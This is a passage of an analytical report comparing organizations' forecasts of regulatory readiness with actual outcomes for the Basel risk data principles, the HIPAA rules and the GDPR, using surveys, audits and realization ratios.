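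Another complaint is that requiring full compliance with all 11 principles hides partial progress, because a bank that does well on most of them still counts as a failure. If a bank had a 90% chance of fully meeting each principle, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 31% chance of meeting all 11. It would need about a 94% chance on each to have an even chance overall. The principles overlap, so the real odds are better. By 2022, most banks had a rating of 3 or 4 on most principles.

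Partial measures show a similar pattern, though. In 2014, 20 of the 30 banks forecast that they would fully comply with the IT principle by the deadline. In the assessment published in 2017, half of the 30 were still materially non-compliant with it or had not implemented it at all. Even if that half included all 10 banks that had expected to be late, at least five of the 20 that had forecast full compliance were not close to it.

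PwC calculated that the average rating across all principles rose only from 3.14 in 2019 to 3.17 in 2022. If 29 of 34 banks had reached a 4 on every principle, as forecast, and the other five had stayed at the average, it would have risen to about 3.87. The banks achieved roughly 4% of the improvement they had forecast. Ratings on governance and on the timeliness of data fell, and one bank dropped to a 1 for governance.

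The pandemic explains at most part of the third forecast's failure. Nobody in 2019 could have planned for it, and it must have diverted some staff and money, but 10 banks were due to finish by the end of 2019, before it began. The first two forecasts also failed without any such disruption.

A more serious problem is that supervisors gave the Committee the dates in the second and third rounds. Only the 2013 and 2014 figures are strictly the banks' own readiness forecasts. The later figures mix the banks' plans with their supervisors' judgment, in proportions the Committee didn't publish. But the first forecast alone gives a ratio of 0.06, so the main result doesn't depend on the others.

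In the student experiments, observers were too pessimistic about other people's work. Supervisors doubted the banks' dates in 2014, but the dates they passed on in 2017 and 2019 were about as unrealistic. One possible reason is that they had agreed the banks' implementation plans, which the Committee's 2018 press release mentions. A supervisor who has approved a plan is no longer quite an outsider and may find it awkward to report that the plan will fail.

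### Why the work took so long

In all its main reports, the Committee blames IT projects that depend on one another. A bank that wants a single code for each customer has to change every system that uses the old codes, and each of those systems may already be part of another project with its own budget and schedule. The bank can't produce reliable totals until all this work is finished. A manager who looks at the projects one by one will see that each is probably fine, but if there are 20 projects, each with an independent 95% chance of being on time, the chance that all 20 are on time is only 36%.

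Extra effort late in the process doesn't help much either. When the Committee asked in 2014 whether banks could speed up projects due to finish after the deadline, several replied that speeding one up would harm others and produce a worse system. Only one bank said that year that it needed no large-scale IT programme to comply. The Committee did not name it, so we can't tell whether it was the bank that later met the deadline.

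Banks knew about this problem from the start. It was the main reason the 10 pessimistic banks gave in 2013, industry representatives raised it again when discussing the 2014 results, and the Committee repeated it in 2018 and 2020. In 2023 the Committee still found that several banks had set ambitious timelines and had not fully assessed how complex and interdependent their projects were. The planning fallacy predicts that banks would keep setting optimistic dates despite a known record, but banks that wanted to reassure their supervisors would be expected to do the same.

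In 2014, banks described their projects as high priority, and those that mentioned funding said the projects were fully funded. The Committee concluded in 2023 that the projects were often underfunded and too narrow, and that boards and senior managers gave them too little attention. Budgets may have changed in those nine years, but a bank's assurance that a project is fully funded seems to be weak evidence that the project will be finished.

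Some of the delay arose because the projects grew. Many banks extended their programmes from risk data to financial and regulatory reporting, or to more of their subsidiaries. Others gave up on quick fixes and chose to rebuild their systems, which took longer. Mergers brought in new systems that had to work with the old ones. These may have been good decisions, and could have left a bank better governed than one that rushed to meet the deadline. A forecast should still allow for added work, because projects of this size nearly always grow, even if nobody can say in advance how.

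Banks also had little to lose by being late. In 2014, none of the nine or ten banks that expected to miss the deadline for IT thought this would seriously harm its decisions about risk, since staff could fill the gaps by hand. Supervisors could in principle make a non-compliant bank hold more capital or restrict its business, but the Committee found in 2023 that they very rarely did so. They mostly sent follow-up letters and ordered independent reviews. Weak penalties help explain why the work was late, but they explain less of the optimism, because a bank that was in no hurry could have forecast a later date. They may also have meant that a wrong forecast had no consequences for the bank.

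Manual workarounds turned out to be less reliable than banks had assumed. Supervisors wanted detailed figures quickly during the pandemic and the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos. Some banks had to fall back on manual reporting, which took a lot of staff and which they might not have been able to keep up for long. One bank, which had mainly reported totals for the whole group, realized only then that it needed ready access to its exposures to individual trading partners.

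### The position in 2026

The Basel Committee has not published a fourth set of dates. Its January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, contains no ratings either and describes meeting the aims of the principles as "a continuous effort". Some banks still find it hard to produce accurate reports at short notice, and old systems still make it difficult to trace data from their origin to their final use. Banks hope that AI will help, but its use for this purpose is at an early stage and it needs good data.

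It is reasonable to treat compliance as continuous, because a bank that is ready one year may not be ready the next if it merges, launches products or replaces systems. But no one can check a readiness forecast for a requirement that has no end date. In *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, Kutler (2026) called the newsletter a "friendly reminder" and contrasted it with the tougher approach of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

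The ECB published guidance on risk data in May 2024 and has announced on-site inspections, targeted reviews and annual questionnaires. In its priorities for 2025 to 2027, the ECB (2024) singled out risk data, saying some banks had still not fixed major shortcomings despite years of engagement with supervisors. Its priorities for 2026 to 2028, published on its website, again call on banks to remedy material weaknesses "effectively and promptly". *Supervisory Priorities for 2026*, by the consulting firm Management Solutions, lists the weaknesses as poor data governance, fragmented IT, insufficient quality controls and late risk reports, and the banks had already described most of these in 2014.

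According to *Resilience Redefined*, a summary of the same priorities by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, the ECB has launched a strategy for the whole banking system to deal with these persistent problems. In its review of the banks it supervises, the ECB (2025) said it was ready to impose enforcement measures on those that did not adequately remedy long-standing deficiencies. If it does, banks will have a stronger reason to finish the work, and perhaps to be more careful about the dates they promise.

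## US health care and the HIPAA deadlines, 2003 to 2005

US health care organizations faced three different HIPAA rules within two years, whereas the banks kept setting new dates for meeting one set of principles. Phoenix Health Systems and HIMSS surveyed the health care organizations about all three rules, and the results show which kinds of requirement the industry could forecast its readiness to meet.

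The three HIPAA rules apply to health care providers, payers (insurers and other health plans), and clearinghouses, which convert claims from one format to another. The privacy rule limits how these organizations may use and disclose patients' information and gives patients rights over it, such as seeing their own records. The security rule requires safeguards for electronic patient data. Most organizations had to comply with the privacy rule by April 14, 2003, and with the security rule by April 20, 2005, according to the *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* from the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces both rules for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The transactions rule, which requires standard electronic formats for claims and payments, had a deadline of October 16, 2003.

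Phoenix and HIMSS received 697 survey responses in April 2003, 571 that summer, 540 in June 2004, 400 in January 2005 and 383 in June 2005. The respondents changed from round to round. At least in 2006, the sponsors recruited respondents through HIMSS notices and a Phoenix newsletter, according to eWeek's *HIPAA Compliance*. Their readers probably took more interest in HIPAA than others in the industry, so the surveys may overestimate the industry's readiness.

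| Rule and group | Forecast readiness | Reported readiness | Realization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, providers | 75% (January 2003) | 78% (April 2003) | 1.04 |
| Privacy, payers | 83% (January 2003) | 68% (April 2003) | 0.82 |
| Transactions, providers | 74% (July 2003) | 65% (June 2004) | 0.88 |
| Transactions, payers | 79% (April 2003) | 62% (June 2004) | 0.78 |
| Transactions, payers | 62% (July 2003) | 62% (June 2004) | 1.00 |
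| Security, providers | 87% (June 2004) | 43% (June 2005) | 0.49 |
| Security, providers | 74% (January 2005) | 43% (June 2005) | 0.58 |
| Security, payers | 91% (June 2004) | 74% (June 2005) | 0.81 |
| Security, payers | 80% (January 2005) | 74% (June 2005) | 0.93 |

The transactions outcomes date from eight months after the deadline, which flatters those forecasts.

### Privacy: a three-month rush

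In January 2003, only 9% of providers and 5% of payers had finished preparing for the privacy rule. Even so, 75% of providers and 83% of payers expected to comply fully by April 14, according to Medicare Compliance & Reimbursement's *Providers Adopt 'Just-in-Time' Approach to HIPAA Compliance*. PLANSPONSOR's *Providers Are HIPAA Privacy Compliant* (2003) reports that 78% of providers said they complied in April, slightly more than had expected to. Only 68% of payers complied by then, but 85% did by July, according to HIPAA Regulatory Alert's *Survey shines light on HIPAA compliance efforts* (2003).

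A forecast extrapolated from the 9% in January would have been far too pessimistic. Many providers had deliberately put off the work because they feared HHS would change the rule at the last minute.

Providers could do much of this work quickly. Among those that called themselves compliant, 98% had posted and distributed a privacy notice, 97% were obtaining patients' authorizations and 91% had documented their policies. A small team can do most of that with standard forms. Only 71% were monitoring their own compliance, and only 60% had all the required contracts with outside companies that handle patient data.

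Part B Insider's *Physicians Still Lag on HIPAA, Survey Says* points out that these gaps existed among the "privacy-compliant" providers. At least 40% of those providers therefore did not fully comply. At most 47% of all providers (60% of 78%) had done everything, which lowers the realization ratio from 1.04 to at most 0.62. The sponsors applied an even stricter test in 2006, when they wrote that no provider in that survey or any earlier one had shown that it complied with every key provision, according to AuntMinnie's *HIPAA security still problematic* (2006). By that standard the ratio is zero. More specific questions to the same respondents were enough to reveal this reporting error without an audit.

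After April 2003, reported compliance among providers stopped rising. It was 77% that July, 78% in both 2005 rounds, 80% in January 2006 and 78% the following summer. Providers that had missed the deadline kept predicting that they would soon comply. AuntMinnie's *HIPAA compliance encountering rocky road* reports that 22% of providers were non-compliant in June 2004, and that 71% of these expected to finish within three months. If they had succeeded, about 6% of providers would have remained non-compliant. Instead, 16% were non-compliant in January 2005 and 20% a year later. AuntMinnie's *HIPAA compliance remains inconsistent* (2006) reports that non-compliant providers were by then again expecting to comply within six months, as they had in surveys since 2004.

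Phoenix and HIMSS inferred that about a fifth of organizations were unable or unwilling to comply. A forecast from an organization that has already missed the deadline deserves less trust than the same forecast made before it, because most organizations that could finish quickly have done so, leaving those with the hardest problems or the least interest.

### Transactions: waiting for trading partners

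Forecasts of readiness for the transactions rule fell well before the deadline of October 16, 2003. In the spring, 79% of payers expected to handle all the required transactions by that date, but by the summer only 62% still expected to, according to AuntMinnie (2003). Over the same months, the share fell from 68% to 46% among software vendors and from 86% to 63% among clearinghouses.

Among providers, 74% still expected to make all the necessary changes by October. That is hard to reconcile with the vendors' forecasts, because many providers needed the vendors' software. The largest vendors, with revenues above $100 million, were the least confident, at 39%.

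On September 23, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of this rule, announced that it would keep accepting non-compliant claims after the deadline. CMS had assessed its trading partners' readiness itself, but HIPAA Regulatory Alert reports that the Phoenix and HIMSS survey also contributed to the decision. Organizations that forecast failure may therefore have affected the outcome by helping to bring about a reprieve, which gave everyone less reason to be ready.

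By June 2004, 62% of payers reported full compliance, the same share that had forecast it the previous summer, but they were eight months late. Only 44% of payers and 44% of providers were conducting all the transactions their business required. By that measure, the ratio of actual compliance to the summer forecast falls from 1.00 to 0.71 for payers and from 0.88 to 0.59 for providers.

A year later, about 80% of both payers and providers claimed full compliance. According to AuntMinnie, 68% of the payers and 44% of the providers that made this claim were conducting all required transactions. That works out to about 54% of all payers and 35% of all providers.

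Many of these claims were true, but "compliant" meant only that an organization was able to use the new system, which is a poor guide to whether anyone was using it. An average of 55% of providers and payers still had trading partners that could not handle some of the transactions their own systems could produce. Each side tended to blame the other. In June 2004, 51% of providers said that their payers were not ready, while 62% of payers said that they could conduct transactions that their providers could not yet process. The change of medical codes in 2015 also depended on trading partners but went much better, so such dependence does not make failure inevitable.

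### Security: why payers came closer

Both groups also lowered their forecasts for the security rule as the deadline approached, but the providers lowered theirs by less than a third of the amount needed to match the outcome. The banks' forecast had similarly fallen only part of the way, from 20 banks to 16. When a forecast is falling shortly before a deadline, the outcome will probably be lower still.

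Payers came much closer to their forecast than providers did. In June 2005, 74% of payers reported compliance, compared with the 80% that had expected to comply. Only about 77 payers answered that round, so sampling error could move their figure by about 10 points either way, but that is too little to explain the 31-point gap between payers and providers. Only 30% of payers had complied in January, so they gained 44 of the 50 percentage points they had forecast, while providers gained 25 of 56.

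The rule was probably easier for payers than for providers. In January, 32% of payers and 55% of providers called audit controls difficult, according to *Survey*, and 34% of payers and 49% of providers said the same of risk analysis and risk management. An insurer does most of its work in offices, whereas a hospital has to protect data in wards, laboratories and operating rooms without slowing care. The results by size fit this explanation. AuntMinnie reports that only 9% of hospitals with at least 400 beds complied that January, compared with 18% of smaller institutions.

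Payers also had a stronger motive. They worried much more than providers about bad press, according to Health Imaging's *HIPAA compliance, um, no thanks*.

Payers had overestimated their readiness for the privacy rule, while providers had forecast theirs almost exactly. Payers had also cut their transactions forecast by 17 points within a few months. These results suggest that payers were not simply better forecasters than providers. An industry's accurate forecast for one rule is therefore weak evidence that its next forecast will be accurate if the new rule requires a different kind of work.

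In June 2005, most of the organizations that had missed the security deadline expected to comply within three to four months. If just over half of the late organizations had done so, compliance would have reached about 72% among providers and 87% among payers by October. In January 2006, it was 55% among providers and 72% among payers, and the organizations that were still late expected to finish within six months. That summer, compliance was 56% among providers and 80% among payers. Only 42 payers responded, so their eight-point rise could easily be due to chance.

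The January 2006 figures contain errors. AuntMinnie gives a total of 294 respondents but lists 261 providers and 63 payers, which makes 324. More seriously, AuntMinnie's article on the summer round puts January compliance below 50% for every type of provider, so the average cannot be 55%. If the true figure was nearer 40%, providers made no progress in the second half of 2005. Either way, they gained only 13 points in the year after June 2005, although their forecasts implied at least twice that in four months.

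### The missing penalties

The two obstacles to compliance that respondents named most often in June 2005 were that they expected no legal consequences and no public relations problems from non-compliance.

They were right about the legal consequences. By the summer of 2006, people had filed more than 19,000 complaints under the privacy rule, and the government had imposed no fines. Phoenix and HIMSS argued that this leniency discouraged organizations from complying if nobody had yet complained about them.

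Weak enforcement may explain why providers rushed to meet the privacy deadline in 2003 but not the security deadline in 2005. Before April 2003, nobody knew how strict the government would be. Two years later, providers had seen that it was not fining anyone. A provider could have sincerely expected in January 2005 to finish by April, then put more urgent work first. The difference between the privacy and security work is at least as good an explanation, because providers could not produce the audit controls needed for security from a standard form.

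Financial pressure apparently could not overcome all the obstacles to complying with the transactions rule. CMS planned to return non-compliant claims from October 2005, which would delay payment. Yet reported compliance among providers rose from about 80% in June 2005 to 84% in January 2006, then fell to 72% that summer. Among payers, it fell from 80% to 73% and stayed there. In January 2006, respondents blamed too little management support and money, unfinished software installation and unclear information from CMS. By the summer, 41% of non-compliant providers did not know whether or when they would fully adopt the standard transactions.

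Penalties under the privacy and security rules remain rare. In 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights resolved 28,228 complaints, and nine of the resulting investigations ended in a financial settlement or penalty. Another 13 investigations, opened for other reasons, ended the same way.

### What federal auditors found

All the outcomes described so far are self-reported. Congress first required regular audits in 2009, and the Office for Civil Rights completed its first round in 2012, using the accounting firm KPMG. *HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits* (Rinker, 2013) presented the results for 115 organizations. The auditors spent three to five working days at each one, interviewing managers and checking records.

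Of the 59 providers that the auditors checked against the security rule, 58 had at least one problem. More importantly, 47 had no complete and accurate risk analysis, which is an assessment of what could go wrong with the patient data an organization holds. Without one, an organization can't sensibly choose its safeguards. The rule requires a risk analysis, so at most 12 providers, or 20%, could have been fully compliant seven years after the deadline.

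Dividing that 20% by the 74% that had forecast compliance in January 2005 gives 0.27, less than half the ratio based on self-reports. The comparison is rough because the auditors examined different organizations, including many small practices, and a provider that complied in 2005 may have let its risk analysis go out of date. But providers also had seven more years to prepare, so their 2005 self-reports probably overstated compliance.

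Health plans did better in the audits, as payers had in the surveys. Fifteen of the 35 plans (43%) had an adequate risk analysis. Nine of the 13 organizations with no problems were health plans, although eight of the plans had an easier audit because they had to pass only one privacy check.

The auditors also recorded a cause for each problem. The most common, at 30%, was that the organization did not know about the requirement, and most of these cases involved duties that the rules state explicitly. Risk analysis was among the security requirements that organizations most often overlooked. A compliance officer who had never heard of a requirement could honestly report in a survey that the organization complied. However, Rinker also lists intentional misrepresentation among the difficulties the auditors met, along with new policies that organizations had not yet trained their staff to follow.

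The next round of audits, in 2016 and 2017, covered 166 providers, plans and clearinghouses, which the HHS Office for Civil Rights drew at random from groups of different types and sizes. According to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), the office checked 63 of them on security and rated each from 1 (in compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt to comply). On risk analysis, none earned a 1 and nine (14%) earned a 2, meaning they substantially met the requirement. On risk management, which means acting on the risks found, 94% got a 3 or worse.

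These audits may have been somewhat harsh. The office judged organizations by documents they had to send within ten working days, and some sent the wrong ones. Of the 56 that replied to its draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request. But many of the failures were substantial. Some organizations submitted template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them, and others assumed that a security product they had bought satisfied the whole rule.

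The audits covered only eight of 180 requirements, according to Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024), so the share complying with all 180 was probably lower than 14%. None of the 2012 audits led to a penalty, according to TeachPrivacy. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* that oversight of the audit programme had not been effective at improving cybersecurity.

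It is unclear when the office resumed its audits. The office announced on its web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, last reviewed in December 2024, that it had begun auditing 50 organizations and would publish the results. But it told Congress that it had started no audits in 2024, for lack of money.

Investigations after cyberattacks are a poor substitute for audits. In April 2026, HHS announced settlements with four organizations that had suffered ransomware attacks. Investigators found that all four had failed to carry out a proper risk analysis. If 86% of organizations fail this requirement, as in the 2016–2017 audits, the chance that four picked at random would all fail is about 55%, so the settlements are weak evidence of whether readiness has improved.

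According to Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, HHS has since updated the privacy rule to give patients faster access to their records but has delayed a stricter security rule until at least July 2027. The proposed security rule would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association, a trade group, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that this forces organizations to guess what compliance means. If the final rule keeps that wording, two hospitals that both forecast compliance may mean different things by it.

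## European data protection law and the May 2018 deadline

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018, after a two-year grace period. It covers organizations anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour.

Ponemon Institute's *The Race to GDPR* (2018) lists the law's main duties. An organization must report a breach of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours or justify the delay. On request, it must give people a copy of the data it holds about them, erase it, or hand it over in a form another company can use. It must build data protection into new systems from the start, and some organizations must appoint a data protection officer. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

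To do all this reliably, an organization needs to know where all its personal data are. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2018) describes large companies with old data in filing cabinets, thumb drives and cloud services. Like the proposed HIPAA security rule, the law calls for "appropriate" safeguards instead of a fixed list, which leaves room for interpretation. In the IAPP's survey that year, 19% of respondents thought their organization would never fully comply.

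### Forecasts from 15% to 98%

MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018) pointed out that four surveys in one week of April 2018 gave very different answers about how many companies would be ready. They came from the Ponemon Institute, whose survey the law firm McDermott Will & Emery sponsored, and from Netsparker, Crowd Research Partners and the World Federation of Advertisers. Three more surveys widen the range. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in technology, surveyed its members for *GDPR* (2018). The analytics company SAS ran a survey that Software Magazine covered in *SAS Releases Survey on GDPR*, and the accounting firm Deloitte questioned organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

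| Survey | Respondents | Forecast for the deadline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netsparker | over 300 security executives | Did not expect to miss it | 98% |
| World Federation of Advertisers | 44 people at 34 companies | Planned to be fully compliant | 95% |
| Ponemon Institute | 1,003 people in the US and EU | Expected to be in compliance | 52% |
| SAS | 183 business people | Expected to be compliant | 46% |
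| Crowd Research Partners | 531 IT, security and compliance professionals | Expected to be fully compliant | 40% |
| ISACA | 3,817 members | Expected to be "100%" compliant | 29% |
| Deloitte | not given | Expected to be fully compliant | 15% |

Question wording probably accounts for a good part of the spread between surveys, and it can matter a lot within one small group. In the advertisers' survey, 95% planned to be fully compliant, but MarTech's figures imply that only about 70% thought this likely and at most 40% thought it certain.

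Another cause of the gap is that 31% of ISACA's respondents didn't know whether they would be ready, compared with 8% of Ponemon's. Excluding them raises ISACA's forecast to 42% and Ponemon's to 57%, which narrows the gap from 23 points to 15. MarTech reported that 60% of the companies in the Ponemon survey would be ready, but that figure counts everyone who didn't know as ready.

Many of those who forecast compliance were not very sure of it. Ponemon asked respondents to rate their confidence in meeting the deadline from 1 to 10, and only 26% chose 7 or higher, so at least half of the 52% who expected to comply gave a lower rating. Only 10% expected to comply before May 25, while 42% expected to comply on the day itself. The banks had also named the deadline as their finishing date and, as with the banks, many respondents may have started from the legal date instead of a project plan.

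Even reports of a single survey differed. Software Magazine reports that 46% of SAS's respondents expected to be compliant, but SAS's *With GDPR deadline fast approaching, less than half ready for audit* (2018) describes the same 46% as people who felt they would be ready for an audit. PCR's *Under 10% of firms are GDPR compliant* (2018) gives the figure as 49%.

Deloitte's 15% is low partly because most of the organizations weren't aiming for full compliance. They wanted a "risk-based, defensible position", which presumably means fixing the most dangerous gaps first and being able to justify the remaining gaps to a regulator. Such an organization could finish its plan on time and still count as non-compliant.

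IAPP's *Timelines for GDPR Compliance* pooled 12 surveys with 10,247 respondents in total, though only ten of the surveys covered timing. About 41% of respondents were fully compliant by the deadline or expected to be, and another 32% expected to be somewhat compliant by then and to finish later. The large total doesn't make this a better forecast, because ISACA supplied more than half of the respondents and its survey dominates the average. The pool also runs from September 2016 to July 2018, so it mixes forecasts with reports that organizations made after the deadline.

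### The source of Capgemini's 78%

The best-known comparison of forecast and outcome comes from *Championing Data Protection and Privacy Report* (2019), a press release by the consulting firm Capgemini. In it, Capgemini reported that 78% of companies had expected to be prepared by May 2018, but only 28% were compliant over a year later. The realization ratio is 0.36, lower than any of the self-reported ratios in health care.

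Yet a week before the deadline, Capgemini announced in *85% of firms struggle to comply with GDPR by deadline* (2018) that 85% of firms in Europe and the United States would not be ready on time. Both this figure and the 78% who expected to be on time come from a survey of 1,000 executives at companies with revenues above $1 billion, conducted in March and April 2018. If the 85% is also the firms' own estimate, the two figures must define being on time differently.

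Capgemini's full report, *Seizing the GDPR Advantage*, gives executives' estimates of how much longer their organizations would take to be "completely ready". Only 15% said less than three months, and Capgemini counted the other 85% as late. If anything, the 85% is too low, because a firm that needed ten more weeks in April would also have missed the May 25 deadline.

The 78% does not appear in the 2018 report. The closest match is the question "How ready is your organization for the GDPR?" The chart appears to show that 12% of firms said they were completely compliant, 39% said they were largely compliant and expected to pass all audits, 28% said they were lagging but "working hard" to be ready in time, and 22% said they would be only partially compliant. The first three groups add up to 78%, allowing for rounding.

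The country figures support this explanation. In the 2018 release, 55% of British firms and 51% of German firms said they would be largely or completely compliant. In a Capgemini (2019) infographic, the shares that had expected to be compliant are 83% and 79%, both 28 points higher, which is the size of the lagging group. Capgemini also divided the answers to a 2019 question about a Californian privacy law in the same way, separating firms that would be "partially compliant" from all the others.

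This is still an inference, and the 2018 report puts the lagging and partially compliant groups at 51% combined, whereas 28% and 22% add up to 50%.

If the inference is right, the 78% includes firms that had told Capgemini they were behind schedule. It's a stretch to count working hard to be ready as a forecast of success. The 28% is a much stricter measure, because it includes only firms that believed they fully met the GDPR's requirements and leaves out another 30% that said they were close. Other pairings of the same answers give very different results.

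| Forecast in spring 2018 | Outcome in June 2019 | Realization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 78%: all except the "partially compliant" | 28% compliant | 0.36 |
| About 50%: largely or completely compliant | 28% compliant | 0.56 |
| About 50%: largely or completely compliant | 58% compliant or close to it | 1.16 |
| 15%: completely ready within three months | 28% compliant | 1.87 |

Companies can look far too optimistic or far too pessimistic, depending on which pair of figures one compares. Capgemini, like Phoenix in health care, sells compliance services, and both of its headlines were good for that business. Anyone citing the 78% and the 28% together should explain what each one measures.

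### A fairer comparison over 15 months

The question about time is a better test because it asked about complete readiness and the answers extend to the date of the next survey.

| Time still needed in March–April 2018 | Share of firms | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 15% | 15% |
| 3–6 months | 29% | 44% |
| 6–9 months | 31% | 75% |
| 9–12 months | 17% | 92% |
| 12–15 months | 6% | 98% |
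| More than 15 months | 3% | 101% (rounding) |

Nearly all the firms expected to be completely ready within 15 months. Capgemini ran its second survey in June 2019, about 14 months after the first. By the firms' own forecasts, 92% should have been ready by then, even excluding those that expected to take 12 to 15 months. The full report on the second survey, *Championing Data Protection and Privacy*, found 28% compliant, so the ratio of actual to forecast readiness was 0.30. Counting firms that were close to compliance raises the ratio to 0.63.

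This is much better evidence of optimism than the 78%. If each firm had named a period in which it had at least an even chance of finishing, Manski's reasoning implies that at least 46% should have been compliant. Only 28% were, and sampling error is only about three points either way. However, 58% were compliant or close to it, which is above the 46% minimum, so some firms may have missed their forecasts by a small margin.

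The second survey added companies from India and Norway, and replaced manufacturing and car companies with health care and consumer products companies. These changes can't explain much of the gap. In the eight countries that both surveys covered, the share of firms that were compliant in 2019 ranged from 18% to 35%. In the six industries for which Capgemini published both a forecast and an outcome, it ranged from 23% to 35%, also far below 92%.

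A change in standards is a more serious possibility. Capgemini let firms decide what compliance meant, and they may have become stricter as they learned more about the law, as some banks did. One executive estimated that the company was "maybe 75% to 80% compliant on the average", a level the same executive might have called "completely ready" a year earlier.

The forecasts were also a poor guide to which countries would do best. Italian firms were slightly more optimistic than German firms by Capgemini's later measure (82% against 79%), but 21% of them were compliant in 2019, compared with 33% of German firms. Across the eight countries, the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.45, which could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

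A second pair of surveys shows a smaller gap between forecast and outcome. *Keeping Pace in the GDPR Race* (Ponemon, 2019) surveyed 1,263 organizations and found that most had missed the deadline. About a year after it, 29% in China and 32% in Japan said they were fully compliant. The American and European shares were more than 10 points above China's, which puts them at 39% or more. The ratio of that share to the 52% that had forecast compliance by May 2018 is at least 0.75. But another 40% had expected to comply later, and most of them were apparently still working on it. Of all respondents in 2019, 54% said the work had taken longer than they expected.

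Forecasts made after the deadline were no more cautious. PYMNTS's *Global GDPR Compliance Rates Remain Low* reports a Dimensional Research survey in which 21% of British and American firms said they complied and more than 90% of businesses planned to comply fully by the end of 2019. In mid-2019, Capgemini put compliance at 28%.

The research firm Gartner made a more accurate forecast than the organizations themselves. IT Business Edge's *Not Fully GDPR Compliant?* reports that Gartner predicted more than half of organizations would not fully comply by the end of 2018. Every later survey described here supports that prediction, though it was a safe one because "more than half" covers anything from 51% to 100%.

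### Why two surveys in one week differed threefold

Two days before Capgemini announced its figure of 28%, the IAPP published one of 9%. IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019) describes a survey of 370 privacy professionals in the US and EU that the association ran with the accounting firm EY. Each survey has a sampling error of about three points either way, which is too small to explain the difference.

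The different answer options probably explain most of the threefold difference between the two surveys. The IAPP's respondents could call their firms "very compliant", and 36% did. In Capgemini's results, the next step below compliant was "close to" compliant, with issues still to resolve. A firm with a few minor gaps could choose "very compliant" in the IAPP survey, but in Capgemini's it had to decide whether it was compliant or not. Combining the top two groups gives 45% for the IAPP and 58% for Capgemini, which removes most of the difference.

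The respondents also differed. People who handle privacy every day know where the gaps are, but Capgemini's sample of senior executives included IT executives as well as privacy specialists. This difference could explain some of the remaining 13 points.

The surveys' figures on fines are harder to reconcile. In the IAPP survey, 2% of respondents said their organizations had been fined under the GDPR, while Capgemini reports that more than 20% of firms said Germany or the UK had fined them. The question of whether a firm has been fined leaves little room for interpretation. Large companies may attract more fines, but a tenfold difference suggests that some of Capgemini's respondents misunderstood the question or that the two samples had very little in common. This is a reason to treat Capgemini's other figures, including the 28%, with some caution.

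The IAPP's own surveys are easier to compare with each other. In 2018, 44% of respondents at firms subject to the GDPR rated their compliance at 8 or more out of 10. A year later, 45% chose "fully" or "very" compliant, which suggests that firms made almost no progress, although the scale had changed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *GDPR* that 44% of businesses believed they were "entirely compliant", but the IAPP had described that group as fully compliant "or close to it".

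IAPP's *Getting to GDPR Compliance* found before the deadline that 84% of American privacy professionals expected to be compliant in time, while more than a quarter of those in the EU expected to be late. In the 2018 survey, 53% of the Americans and 38% of the Europeans gave their firms at least 8 out of 10. The ratio of these high scores to the earlier expectations of compliance is 0.63 for the Americans and slightly above 0.5 for the Europeans. The IAPP wondered whether the Americans' higher scores were "cowboy bravado". SAS had found the reverse among business people in general, with 30% of American organizations and 53% of those in the EU expecting to be compliant. American firms that employ a privacy specialist are probably unusual, and a survey of specialists leaves out the firms that had barely started.

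Thomson Reuters (2019) found that 79% of companies were either failing to meet regulatory requirements or having trouble keeping up with them. The remaining 21% is not the compliance rate, because a company that keeps up with difficulty still complies.

### Why the work slowed down

In ISACA's survey, 59% of respondents named finding and mapping their data as a main challenge, the most common answer. To erase a customer's data under the GDPR, a company must first find every copy. A year after the deadline, the obstacle firms most often reported to Capgemini was adapting their existing IT systems (38%). Banks had the same problem with risk data.

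Some firms also underestimated how much work the public would create. In 2018, 71% of the executives in Capgemini's survey thought consumers would take no significant action over how companies used their data. By June 2019, 90% of firms had received queries from the public under the GDPR, and 13% had received more than 5,000. Answering these queries may leave staff less time to finish the systems that would make the work easier. The IAPP found in 2018 that more than half of firms handled access requests entirely by hand.

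Money became scarcer as well, at least among the IAPP's respondents. Their average privacy budget fell from $2.1 million in 2017 to $1.0 million in 2018, mainly because the largest companies cut back. The IAPP's explanation is that the big GDPR projects had come to an end. But 56% of the firms subject to the law did not yet consider themselves compliant or close to it, and 65% of respondents called their budget insufficient. It seems that many companies had budgeted for a deadline and wound down the project when the date passed, whether or not they had finished. That would help explain why the IAPP's figures hardly moved in the following year. (The 2018 survey also included more Europeans, so the fall in budgets may not be exactly as large as it appears.)

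### What others could check

As in health care, answers to more specific questions suggest that the self-reported compliance rates are too high. In Ponemon's 2019 survey, only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their organization could report a breach within 72 hours, as the law requires, yet at least 29% of respondents in every region claimed full compliance. Even if everyone who was highly confident also claimed full compliance, at least 38% of those claiming it were not highly confident that they could meet one of the law's best-known duties. According to McDermott Will & Emery's summary of the results, 49% of the Chinese respondents subject to the GDPR were still not familiar with it, so some of the 29% there who claimed full compliance may not have known what it involved.

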